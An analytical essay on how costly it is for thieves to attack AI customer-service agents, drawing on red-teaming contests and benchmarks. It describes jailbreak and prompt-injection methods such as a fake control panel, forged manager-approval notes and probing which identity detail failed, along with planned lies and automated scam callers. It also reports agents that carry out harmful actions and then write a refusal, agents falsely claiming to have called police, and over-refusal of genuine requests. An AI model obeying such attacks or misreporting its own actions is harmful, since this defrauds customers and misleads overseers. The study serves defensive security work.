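According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the prizes totaled $171,800. About half went to the players who beat the most combinations of model and scenario. Each success earned a small share of another $45,000, and bonuses went to players who were first to beat a model on every scenario in a wave. Players could score only once per combination. The rules banned automated tools and second accounts, and players could not share their methods until a month after the competition ended.

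### What counted as a success

When the task was to make the agent take an action, a program checked the agent's tool calls, for example to see whether it had changed a record belonging to someone other than the current user. When the task was to make the agent produce forbidden text, three language models voted on whether it had. Players who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK institute.

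Some players fooled the judges instead of the agent. One player had to make an agent break its rule against writing French, and asked it to repeat "week-end" a hundred times. Another had to make an agent knowingly sell insulin for ten times the legal maximum of $35 a vial. The player told the agent that the vials were ten times as concentrated, and the agent sold them for $350 each.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* treats the insulin sale as a false success because the agent believed it was following the law. But the player still got the forbidden sale, which would have satisfied a thief. The player did so by telling an ordinary lie about the facts, much like the callers who falsely told mobile carriers that their SIM cards were faulty. For scenarios that required deliberate wrongdoing, the official definition of success therefore excludes the simplest kind of social engineering.

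### Direct requests and hidden instructions

In a direct attack, the player wrote to the agent as its user. In an indirect attack, the player wrote something the agent would read while working for somebody else, such as a product description or a CV. Success rates for the two were very different:

| What the agent did wrong | Direct | Hidden in content |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
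| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Pursued a goal that conflicted with its rules | 7.0% | No figure |
| All scenarios | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These percentages are per user session. A session could apparently include several attempts, which would explain why the overall rate of 12.7% is so much higher than the rate per attempt.

Typing a false story into a support chat is a direct attack, so the lower rates are the better guide to that case. The higher rates apply to attacks like Zenity's emails and Noma's web form. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern in OpenAI's tests of a newer model: few direct attacks succeeded, but more did when the text arrived through tools and outside content.

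But one of the best players, who used the name Clovis Mint, told Croft that hidden instructions were much harder. Perhaps weaker players avoided those scenarios, which raised the success rate among those who tried them. The table doesn't separate the difficulty of a task from the skill of the players who chose it.

### Why 3.5% is not an attacker's chance

Gray Swan (2025) published attempt and success counts for each model, which total 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 attempts, or 3.5%. Success rates by model ranged from 1.47% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

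The 3.5% success rate is a share of attempts. It understates a determined attacker's chance of success, because an attacker can make many attempts and needs only one to work. The rate also combines beginners with experts, and first guesses with the final versions of carefully developed attacks. The scoring lowered it further, because players had no reason to reuse a working method on the same target, whereas a thief would reuse it as often as possible.

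Five players tied for first place on the leaderboard with exactly 924 successes each, counting one per combination of model and scenario. Pairing 21 models with 44 scenarios gives 924 combinations, and the prize rules allowed for 21 or 22 models in each wave. Gray Swan does not explain the tie, but these players had probably beaten every combination available to them. If so, their chance of eventually breaking an agent was close to 100%, while the average attempt had a 3.5% chance of working.

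### Success over many tries

If each attempt works with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 3.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts and a 97% chance in a hundred. This calculation assumes that every target is equally hard, but the 22 models and 44 scenarios varied in difficulty.

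Suppose instead that one scenario in ten is easy, with a 34% chance of success per attempt, and that the other nine are nearly impossible, at 0.05%. The average is 3.4%, almost the same as in the competition. This table shows how many scenarios an attacker would beat by trying each one repeatedly:

| Attempts per scenario | Formula, using the 3.4% average | Actual share beaten, with two groups |
|---|---|---|
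| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% |
| 100 | 97% | 14% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 45% |

Ten attempts are enough to beat nearly all the easy scenarios. After that, almost all further attempts are made on scenarios where they have very little chance of success. Whenever targets differ in difficulty, using their average success rate in the formula overstates the value of persistence. Learning has the opposite effect, because p rises when an attacker improves after each failure.

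Tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show the exaggeration. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. More than a third of the targets withstood a hundred attempts, so they must have been much harder to break than average.

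Repetition was already known to help attackers in 2024. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes and colleagues used a program to make random changes to forbidden requests, such as odd capital letters, and resend them until a model complied. With 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) finds that success grows fairly slowly with the number of tries when the attacker only repeats a request, but that prompt injection can make the growth exponential. More tries would therefore help someone with a good attack more than someone with a bad one.

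### How quickly known attacks worked

After the competition, the organisers ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been part of it. A single attempt succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate approached 100% for most models.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used these tests to find that most agents break within 10 to 100 attempts. The count starts after somebody has found attacks that work, often against a different model, so it leaves out the effort of finding them. A thief starting from nothing would need more attempts, while one who bought or copied a method might need only a few.

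The success rate was 3.5% during the competition and 20% to 60% afterwards, which fits the distinction between probing and the reuse window. The earlier worked example used invented success rates of 2% for a beginner and 50% for someone with a working method. The competition suggests these were about right for the models of early 2025.

The competition also gives a rough check on the assumed cost of five cents per attempt. The organisers spent about $1,000 on computing to test whether attacks transferred between models, or about one cent per run if they ran each of the 4,700 attacks once on each of the 19 models. An attacker's computing costs could be even lower, because the company pays for its support agent's replies.

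### Whether a method works on other models

In the 2025 competition, attacks that beat the most resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Attackers could reuse one attack in a new scenario by changing only the description of the task. This attack succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

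Gray Swan measured this more thoroughly in its next large competition on agents, in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. All the attacks used hidden instructions, and to succeed in nearly every scenario, they also had to make the agent conceal from its user that anything had gone wrong. Players succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%. The rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

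The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks found on weak models worked much less well on stronger ones. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

An attack that had succeeded against a model did not always work again on that model, but on the Claude and GPT models, repeats succeeded at least half the time. Someone who buys a method that works on one of these models might therefore need two tries per victim, which adds little expense when each try costs a few cents.

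One person told models that they were inside a simulation and gave them a fake control panel to obey. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful versions of this attack, with only small changes between them, covering 9 models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

These rates may overstate how well attacks work on other models without changes, because players could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others before the researchers collected their examples. Success against a new target also depends on the software around the model. An attack that persuades the same model at another company is useless if that company's software checks the caller's identity.

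### What transfer does to the cost of a method

Clovis Mint gave Croft an unusually detailed account of developing an attack. The task was to plant a product description that would make a shopping agent reveal its private instructions. One approach worked on every model except the Claude 3.7 Sonnet pair, and the player spent several hours rewording it without success. Clovis Mint then started again with a harmless request, to test whether the model would mistake the planted text for a message from its user. It did, and Clovis Mint had a complete attack within ten minutes.

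The player spent most of those hours on an approach that was never going to work, so they could have learned little about the next idea's chance of success by counting failures. The harmless test was much more useful and, like Noma's question to Agentforce about mixing colours, was unlikely to alarm anybody.

The cost of finding a method, F, is easier to recover if the method works against many companies. Suppose ten companies use ten different models and each new method costs $2,000 to find. If methods never transfer, an attacker must spend $20,000 to find methods that work against all ten. If the first method has a 60% chance of working on each of the other nine models, the attacker needs new methods for an average of 3.6 companies, and the average total falls to $9,200. It may fall further, because some of the later methods will also transfer.

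The most widely useful methods are the hardest to find. In the late-2025 competition, a successful attack took an average of about 12 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Opus 4.5. An attacker with a small budget would do better to develop a method on a weak model and look for companies that use similar models. A better-funded attacker could work on the strongest model and then sell the method or use it widely, which would leave companies with weak models exposed to both kinds of attacker.

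Attacks that transfer between models also weaken the protection that variety gave the twenty groups in Herley's example, because the groups are no longer separate if one attack works on nine models.

The late-2025 competition also shows that the skills of a good caller do not all transfer to attacking AI agents. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts by strategy. Giving the model fake reasoning to follow succeeded most often, at 4.3%, and emotional appeals least often, at 1.6%. Claims of urgency worked 3.3% of the time and claims of authority 3.4%. Redefining words, which had won the first round of Freysa, worked only 1.9% of the time. The differences are uncertain because the average attempt used four strategies, and an emotional appeal might work better in a live chat than in a planted document. Still, a gang that already employs persuasive callers may need different people to attack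 an AI support agent.

### Later contests and newer models

Contests have continued since then, with stronger models and more realistic conditions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) includes a contest against ten models and five defences, with a first prize of $8,000. The contest also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and another player could take that money by finding a shorter one. This rewarded people for improving a method that already worked, as someone selling it might. Dziemian and colleagues write that the study found adaptive attackers could easily get past defences previously reported to have had no successful attacks.

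Gray Swan has repeated its hidden-instruction contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. It has also begun a three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them. The report also gives results for one fixed, well-known attack on eleven models. In one set of 949 trials per model, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on five of them, including the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but 43% of the time on Inkling 1T. A company that chooses a model for its price could therefore be vulnerable to an attack that other models resist.

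The *Beam Model Technical Report* distinguishes the share of attempts that work from the share of scenarios where at least one attempt works. When an automated attacker made up to 200 attempts per scenario, hidden instructions rarely worked on Beam on any single attempt, but at least one attempt succeeded in most scenarios. The second measure matters more for attackers who can automate their attempts and keep trying.

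VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as of May 2026, and only Anthropic's showed how attackers' success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's figures for attack success depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attack worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one had worked reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced that to 57.1%. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test may have been small. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance of working, the rate after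 200 attempts would have been almost 100% rather than 78.6%.

Models have continued to improve. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. That month, Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts had all failed. Willison thought developers' training of models against these attacks was helping. He still advised against using an agent where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

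### Whether newer models change the attacker's sums

The next table applies the earlier cost formula to several success rates, keeping the example's $1 restart cost and 1% stop probability. An automated attempt costs $0.05 and a manual one costs $1.25, as in the Instagram estimate.

| Success rate per attempt | Where the rate comes from | Cost per success, by a program | Cost per success, by hand |
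|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | All models in the 2025 competition | $2.70 | $37 |
| 0.5% | Opus 4.5 in late 2025 | $13 | $253 |
| 0.05% | Highest rate that fits 6,000 straight failures | $121 | $2,521 |
| 50% | A working method | $1.11 | $3.51 |

The third row uses the usual 95% confidence level. If one attempt in 2,000 worked, there would be only a 5% chance of 6,000 failures in a row. The true rate in that challenge could have been much lower, and a better group of attackers could have had a much higher one.

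For an attacker typing by hand, cutting the success rate from 3.5% to 0.5% raises the cost of a success from $37 to $253. That is more than the $80 it cost at the hypothetical human desk, and more than most shopping accounts are worth. For an attacker using a program, the AI agent would still be cheaper than the human desk at 0.5%, but at 0.05% it would be cheaper to phone the human desk.

The last row makes this less reassuring for companies. Newer models make it more expensive to find a method, but whoever finds one pays for the search only once. Even at one success in 2,000 attempts, a program could find its first success for an average of $121, or about 12 cents per victim if the method is used on a thousand people. If the method then worked half the time, each victim would cost another $1.11. A low success rate therefore protects a company well against people who start from scratch,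 but does little once one of them has shared a working method. To make attacks more expensive for everyone, a model would have to make successful attacks hard to repeat as well as hard to find.

The 3.5% and 0.5% rates come from different competitions with different tasks, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of progress. The best model in the 2025 competition had a rate of 1.47%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst model in the later competition, did worse than any model in the earlier one. A company's choice of model has mattered at least as much as the model's release date.

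### How the players differed from thieves

Players could fail repeatedly without losing their accounts, so the stop probability and the restart cost were close to zero. A support desk can raise both. If it blocked an attacker's account after one in ten failed attempts and each new identity cost $50, a program with a 0.5% success rate would spend about $1,055 per success instead of $13. The competitions did not test how many of the successful players would have given up under those conditions.

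The players also had better information than most thieves. They knew exactly what counted as success, and the site showed them immediately whether they had succeeded. In the late-2025 competition, they could see the agent's earlier conversation and the exact action they had to cause. The organisers also asked developers to turn off the filters that would normally screen messages. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks rather than an estimate of what happens in practice.

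Other rules barred players from automating their attempts and, in the 2025 competition, from sharing a method while prizes were available, whereas the Instagram thieves did share theirs. The ban on automation probably matters more, because a person typing one attempt a minute needs over three hours to make 200.

The prizes worked out at less than ten cents per attempt, or about $5.70 an hour if an attempt took a minute, so most players must have wanted something besides money. The top ten got a faster route to job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute, and Croft reports that the company has hired or contracted more than fourteen winners of its contests. Those ten players, in a field of nearly 2,000, accounted for at least 14% of all successes. In the later competition, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. An ordinary criminal would probably do worse than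 these specialists, unless one of them sold the criminal a method.

Players in the competitions did not risk arrest, so the number of attempts is a poor guide to how many criminals would try. They also did not have to complete a theft. In one scenario, players succeeded by making an agent send an email promoting a worthless cryptocurrency to at least ten people. A real fraudster would still have to get the email past spam filters, find readers who believed it and keep those readers' money.

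## Simulated customer-service agents and automated attackers

Players in the public competitions had to type their own attempts. Researchers have also tested AI support agents against automated attackers, which better resemble a thief working at scale. By running the same dishonest request many times against different models, researchers can see more clearly what makes an attack succeed.

### Dishonest customers at an airline and a shop

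In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, one language model plays the customer and another plays the agent. The agent has a written policy, a database of bookings or orders, and tools for changing the records. Customers ask for things like flight cancellations or help with retail orders. The test scores the agent by comparing its tool calls with a list of correct ones. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, but none sets out to deceive the agent.

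In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) turned τ-bench into a security test. They kept the 20 of 50 airline tasks in which granting the customer's request would break a rule. For the retail tasks, they added a rule that the agent must confirm a customer's identity before any sensitive action, gave the agent a tool for doing so, and wrote 30 tasks based on that rule. They counted an attack as a success only if the agent took the forbidden action the customer wanted.

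The automated attacker CRAFT divides the work among four AI agents. A policy reader identifies the rules that block the request. A planner invents facts that would make the request acceptable, and an adviser lists true facts that the customer should not mention. A fourth agent conducts the conversation and adapts to the replies. For example, to cancel a ticket that does not qualify, the customer might claim to have insurance and avoid mentioning the fare type. This is ordinary lying, which a well-prepared human customer could also do.

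The table shows the airline results with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing both sides.

| What the simulated customer did | Success per attempt | Scenarios beaten within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT's planned lies | 70% | 17 of 20 |
| Emotional pressure | 50% | 13 of 20 |
| Prompt injection | 47.5% | 14 of 20 |
| Plain insistence | 47.5% | 13 of 20 |
| Asked without a strategy | 42.5% | 12 of 20 |
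| "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak | 35% | 10 of 20 |

A jailbreak is text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. This one did worse than asking without a strategy, perhaps because it made the customer's bad intentions obvious. Each row covers only 80 conversations, so the small differences in the middle of the table mean little, but CRAFT's lead is too large to dismiss. Most of that lead came from the planned lies. Success fell to about 47% without the planner and to 55% without the policy reader, but hardly changed without the adviser.

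In three scenarios, all four of CRAFT's attempts failed. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, this would happen in fewer than one scenario in a hundred. As in the competitions, some targets were much harder than others.

The shop's identity rule was much harder to break than the airline's rules. CRAFT succeeded in 2.5% of attempts against GPT-4o and beat 2 of the 30 scenarios within four attempts. Against Qwen2.5, it succeeded in 31.7% of attempts and beat 14 scenarios. Much of the difference between the shop and the airline is probably because the shop's agent had a tool that could expose a false identity, whereas some airline rules depended on why the customer was cancelling, which only the customer knew.

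Nakash and colleagues also tried three defences that changed what the agent reads. Telling the agent that the policy outranked the customer's wishes did little. Repeating the policy before every reply worked better, especially when the reminder contained only the relevant rules. Even with the best defence, CRAFT still succeeded in more than 80% of scenarios within four attempts, averaged over five models.

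All five models date from 2024. CRAFT also had the company's complete policy, which a thief would have to find or reconstruct by probing. But unlike a real attacker, CRAFT did not learn from one conversation to the next. Once an agent recognised bad intent and refused firmly, the attack usually failed for the rest of that conversation, so a thief would have to open a new chat.

### Refunds, records and other people's orders

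In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of harms. Their simulated customer-service agent could issue refunds and store credit, cancel orders, look up customers and email them. Its written policy limited store credit to $100 per incident.

The researchers first made each harmful request openly. The agents refused nearly all of them, except for some requests for fraudulent refunds and credits, of which GPT-5.4 granted 25% and several other agents granted 10%. Chen and colleagues explain that a refund involves the same tool call whether or not the customer deserves it, so the agent has to check the details against the policy. By contrast, a request to cancel fifty strangers' orders looks wrong even without that check.

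An automated attacker then had up to ten rounds to find a version of each request that worked on an agent built with GPT-5.1. The researchers selected successful attacks and tried them on other models. The results below cover attacks by someone posing as a customer. Because the attacks had already worked once, the success rates are closer to what a thief reusing a known method would achieve than to what a beginner would.

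| Harm | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a false company policy | 100% | 85% | 62% | 8% |
| Fraudulent refunds and credits | 95% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Acting on another customer's order or account | 84% | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| Disclosing another customer's data | 59% | 36% | 14% | 0% |
| Sending abusive emails to a customer | 29% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
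| Cancelling or changing records in bulk | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the six | 65% | 40% | 28% | 1% |

The percentages are consistent with about 100 attacks per model, only seven of them in the abusive-email category, so the smaller differences are unreliable. The broad order still makes sense, with attacks working best when the request resembled normal service. Refund requests fit that description and are also among the most profitable for a thief.

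The results also depended on the program that connected the model to its tools. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 1.3% of the time when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and 17.9% of the time when it ran in OpenClaw, another program for running agents, so a company cannot judge how secure its support desk will be just by knowing which model it uses.

Many of these attacks involved more than typing into a chat. On average across the agents, messages alone succeeded 30.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% when combined with text planted in the company's records. In a related test, the attacker planted notes saying that managers had already approved a large credit, and an agent using Gemini 3 Pro gave the customer $325, although it could have looked up the $100 limit. A customer might be able to write in an order's notes field, but one of the forged notes was an internal back-office note,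 which an outsider could not normally add. The 30.6% is therefore the better guide to what a stranger could do in a support chat.

### Phone agents that reveal which answer was wrong

An AI support agent can refuse a thief's request and still help the thief prepare the next attempt. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) had simulated callers phone eleven AI agents at a fictional bank. Each agent was supposed to reveal nothing until the caller correctly gave their name, the last four digits of a card, and either their address or phone number.

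The agents did well under direct pressure. They correctly handled all 33 calls in which callers tried to use a branch manager's authority to skip the check, and 29 of 33 in which callers claimed to have passed it already. They did much worse when callers probed to learn which detail was wrong, handling 13 of 33 calls correctly.

Suppose a thief has ten possible card endings and ten possible addresses for a customer, collected from leaked databases. If the agent says only that the check failed, the thief may have to try all 100 combinations. If the agent says which detail was wrong, the thief needs at most 19 calls. Every call before the successful one ends in a refusal, so a company that counts refusals as successful defences would miss the problem.

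The agents in a follow-up test, *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), met the identity-check requirement on 99% of the calls that received a verdict. They did much better than the mobile carriers' staff who forgot to check callers in the SIM-swap experiment. But the bank was meant to help every caller in this test, so the 99% measures whether agents remember to check and is little evidence of how well they resist someone trying to get past the check.

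### What simulated victims lost

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much money an average attempt would bring in, which neither CRAFT nor the customer-service tests did. However, its targets were personal assistants that manage someone's messages and bank accounts, not support desks. GPT-5.4 played the attacker and could only send messages. It might pose as the user's mother, say that the user's father was in hospital, and ask for parking money before moving on to larger bills. Half of the 320 tasks were in Chinese and half in English.

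In the Chinese tasks, attacks succeeded in 16.9% of conversations against GPT-6 and 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B. Average losses per conversation, including failed attacks, were ¥67 (roughly $10) for GPT-6 and ¥3,536 (about $500) for Qwen3-8B. The largest loss in a single conversation was more than ¥40,000. In the English tasks, which did not include GPT-6, average losses ranged from $49 for Claude Opus 4.6 to $185 for Qwen3-8B.

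A personal assistant deciding whether a message comes from the user's mother faces much the same problem as a support desk recovering an account. Attacks succeeded much more often when the assistant could not reach the family to check the story. A support desk is in a similar position when a customer has lost both phone and email. Even when the assistants could check, they seldom did, and the best verified fewer than a third of the suspicious claims.

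Adding five safety rules to GPT-5.4's instructions cut attackers' success rate in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%. But with those rules, the model also refused 55% of a separate set of genuine requests, up from 45% without them, and a support desk that refused that many customers would be nearly useless.

Adding prompt injection to the lies raised the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 68.8% but lowered the rate against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35% to 15.6%, apparently because the injected text made Claude more cautious. Average losses fell for most models. He and colleagues found that injection cut short the gradual increase in the sums requested, so assistants either sent a small amount quickly or refused. An attacker who wants large payments may therefore do better by lying without prompt injection.

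The tests also exposed a problem with using transcripts to detect attacks. Some assistants falsely told the attacker they had called the police. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, some agents carried out a harmful action and then wrote a refusal. A fraud team that reads only the chat would wrongly count that attack as a failure, and the attacker could repeat it.

### What an automated attempt costs

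A language model has no memory between replies, so the attacker's program has to send it the whole conversation every time. AI companies charge by the token, which is a short piece of text. If the attacker's instructions take s tokens and each exchange with the support agent adds m tokens, a conversation of n exchanges requires the model to read about

n·s + m·n(n − 1)/2

tokens. CRAFT's conversations could last up to 30 turns. With s = 1,000, m = 150 and n = 30, the model reads 30,000 + 65,250 = 95,250 tokens. If half of each exchange is the attacker's, it writes 2,250.

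Prices vary widely between models, but at an assumed $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the conversation costs about 11 cents, with 9.5 cents for reading and 1.1 cents for writing. Planning might add another cent. Some conversations with the personal assistants lasted 40 rounds, which would cost about 17 cents. The five cents assumed in earlier examples pays for about 18 exchanges.

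These estimates seem reasonable given July 2026 prices. Meyer and colleagues found that an AI phone agent costs between 1.6 and 20.8 cents per call to run, excluding phone charges, and most of that software could work equally well on the caller's side. Attackers may not need an expensive model either. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to attack AI agents, doubling its success rate and raising it above that of a model 84 times its size.

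This table applies the estimates to the measured success rates. The last column also accounts for restarts, using the $1 restart cost and 1% stop probability from the earlier example.

| Target | Success rate per attempt | Computing per success | Total with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with airline rules | 70% | $0.17 | $1.18 |
| Customer-service agents, messages only | 30.6% | $0.39 | $1.41 |
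| GPT-6 as a personal assistant, in Chinese | 16.9% | $1.01 | $2.06 |
| GPT-4o with the shop's identity rule | 2.5% | $4.80 | $6.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 1.3% | $9.23 | $10.99 |

In the first three rows, a $1 identity costs the attacker about as much as the computing, or more. The last row also overstates the attacker's gains, because its 1.3% came entirely from getting the agent to misstate a policy, which is worth little to a thief.

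Finding an effective attack method still takes human work. He et al. spent about an hour designing each attack, with advice from anti-fraud specialists. Against Qwen3-8B, these attacks succeeded 84.3% of the time, while the best set designed by a language model succeeded 31.3% of the time. The model-designed attacks tended to request too much money too soon and to make false claims about the user.

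The budget for Chen and colleagues' whole project gives a rough figure for the discovery cost F. They spent $120,000 on AI services and about 16,000 hours of expert time, or $31 and just over four hours for each of their 3,876 attack tasks. If expert time is valued at $50 an hour, each attack would cost about $240, well below the $2,000 in the earlier example. A thief would not have to build fourteen simulated industries, but would face a real company's filters and blocks.

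### Automated callers at human desks

All these estimates compare a program attacking an AI support agent with a person phoning a human desk. But an attacker can also use a program to phone the human desk. If that works, human desks lose much of the protection that labour costs gave them, and replacing them with AI agents may matter less than these estimates suggest.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built an AI caller from commercial services and had it phone 240 volunteers who were playing a secretary at a fictional company. Each volunteer received three calls, and in one of them the caller tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number. The volunteers did not know the callers were programs.

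The AI caller got the information from 124 of the 240 volunteers, or 52%. It succeeded with 77% of those who had only been told to act professionally and 33% of those who heard that phone scammers had already targeted the company. Of the volunteers who disclosed nothing, 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to transfer the call to a colleague.

An average attack call lasted under two minutes and cost 38.5 cents, most of it for the synthetic voice. Dividing that cost by the success rates gives 50 cents per success among the least-warned volunteers and $1.16 among the most-warned. The true cost per call was probably about four cents lower, because the calculation seems to have charged the tokens the model read at the higher rate for tokens it wrote.

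The volunteers were acting, had nothing to lose and were not following a help desk's identity check, so real staff might be more careful. The technology was also much worse than it is now. Pauses averaged more than two seconds in a quarter of the calls, and 82% of the volunteers later said they had recognised the AI immediately or after a few exchanges, though many had given it the information anyway. By contrast, listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) distinguished AI from human scam calls with 37.5% accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

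AI companies' safeguards may not hold attackers back much. The model that Figueiredo and colleagues used refused to deceive people until the researchers rewrote its instructions. *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) describes a fully automated scam caller. It reports that models' safeguards failed when the program split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps. Those tests used simulated listeners, so they show that a program can produce the calls but not how often people would believe them.

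Criminals already use such callers to seek refunds from retailers' human staff. The reports of those calls don't include a success rate, so it is unclear whether real staff give in as often as the volunteers did.

The next table adds an automated caller to the earlier worked example. The human desk still grants half of all requests and blocks a caller after one in five failed requests.

| Attack | Cost per attempt | Restart cost | Cost per success |
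|---|---|---|---|
| Person phones the human desk | $10 | $50 | $80.00 |
| Program phones the human desk | $0.39 | $50 | $60.78 |
| Program phones the human desk, cheap restarts | $0.39 | $1 | $1.98 |
| Program chats with the AI agent, cheap restarts | $0.05 | $1 | $3.99 |

Automating calls to the human desk cuts the total cost by only about a quarter if each new victim still requires $50 of research and a new phone number. If restarting costs as little at the human desk as it does with the AI agent, the human desk becomes the cheaper target because it is 25 times easier to fool. The objection is therefore right that, per success, an AI support agent is not inherently cheaper to attack than a gullible human desk once programs can make the calls.

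A human support desk still can't handle as many attempts as an AI one. A hundred employees who each take six calls an hour can answer 4,800 calls in an eight-hour day. If thieves' programs made a tenth of those calls, they would get 480 attempts, but honest customers would wait longer and employees would soon start talking about the strange callers. An AI support agent can take 48,000 attempts in a day without keeping anyone waiting. Hold times no longer protect the human desk much, since a program could wait twenty minutes for about 35 cents at Figueiredo and colleagues' phone rates.

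Even with a story that works on half of the human staff, a program could take over only 240 accounts a day through those 480 calls. With the AI agent, it would be limited by the number of accounts worth stealing or by how soon the company noticed.

Automated callers therefore narrow the gap most for ordinary accounts, which were not worth a human caller's time. They make much less difference to attacks on companies as large as Clorox, where the cost of a few phone calls was already trivial.

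### What the simulations leave out

A simulated attack ends when the agent calls the wrong tool. In a real company, other software may still ask for a 2FA code, delay the payment or limit the number of requests. He and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation left out all three. Chen and colleagues note that companies usually still require a person to approve high-impact actions such as refunds. They tested agents without that approval because they expect companies to remove it as automation improves. Until companies do, the success rates in Chen and colleagues' tests overstate how many refunds an attacker would receive.

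The simulations also have no fraud team, so CRAFT could lie to the same airline 80 times without anyone noticing that it kept making the same false insurance claim. The model's stop probability was therefore zero in these tests, and they can't confirm the 1% in the cost table, which is a guess.

The simulated losses in English averaged between $49 and $185 per conversation, hundreds of times the estimated computing cost of 17 cents. If banks reversed 99% of the transfers, the thief would keep between 49 cents and $1.85 per conversation, still more than the computing cost. But the thief would also need money mules, who would probably cost many times more than the computing.

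Cashing out is even harder in the customer-service tests. Someone who talks a shop into giving them $325 in store credit has to spend it at that shop before anyone cancels it. A customer who tricks an airline into refunding a non-refundable ticket gets back only the price of that ticket, and has to buy another one to repeat the trick.

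## Controls and what they do to the attacker's costs

Simulated customers could tell the same airline 80 lies because the tests left out most of the controls a company can put around its agent. These controls change different parts of the attacker's calculation. Software checks and better-trained models lower the success rate p. Identity requirements raise the restart cost r, while limits and alarms raise the stop probability q. Delays and notices reduce how much a thief keeps, and monitoring shortens the reuse window.

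The next table applies the cost formula to the AI agent from the earlier example, where an attempt costs five cents. It compares a beginner, whose attempts work one time in fifty, with a thief whose method works half the time. The sizes of the improvements are invented.

| Control | Cost per success, beginner | Cost per success, working method |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.99 | $1.11 |
| Attempts are ten times less likely to work | $30.99 | $2.19 |
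| A new identity costs $50 instead of $1 | $77.00 | $50.60 |
| One failure in five leads to a block, instead of one in a hundred | $13.30 | $1.30 |
| All three | $5,065 | $241 |

Making identities expensive is the only control that, used alone, costs a thief with a working method more than a couple of dollars. Blocking alone achieves little because the thief pays a dollar and carries on. The three controls together do far more than the sum of their separate effects.

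### Checks that the model cannot override

An authorisation check in ordinary software compares a request with facts that the customer can't supply in the chat. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends limits of this kind because the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. A 2025 attack disguised as a routine work email about a restructuring worked half the time in testing. OpenAI argues that spotting such a message is as hard as spotting a lie, so filters in front of the model usually miss it.

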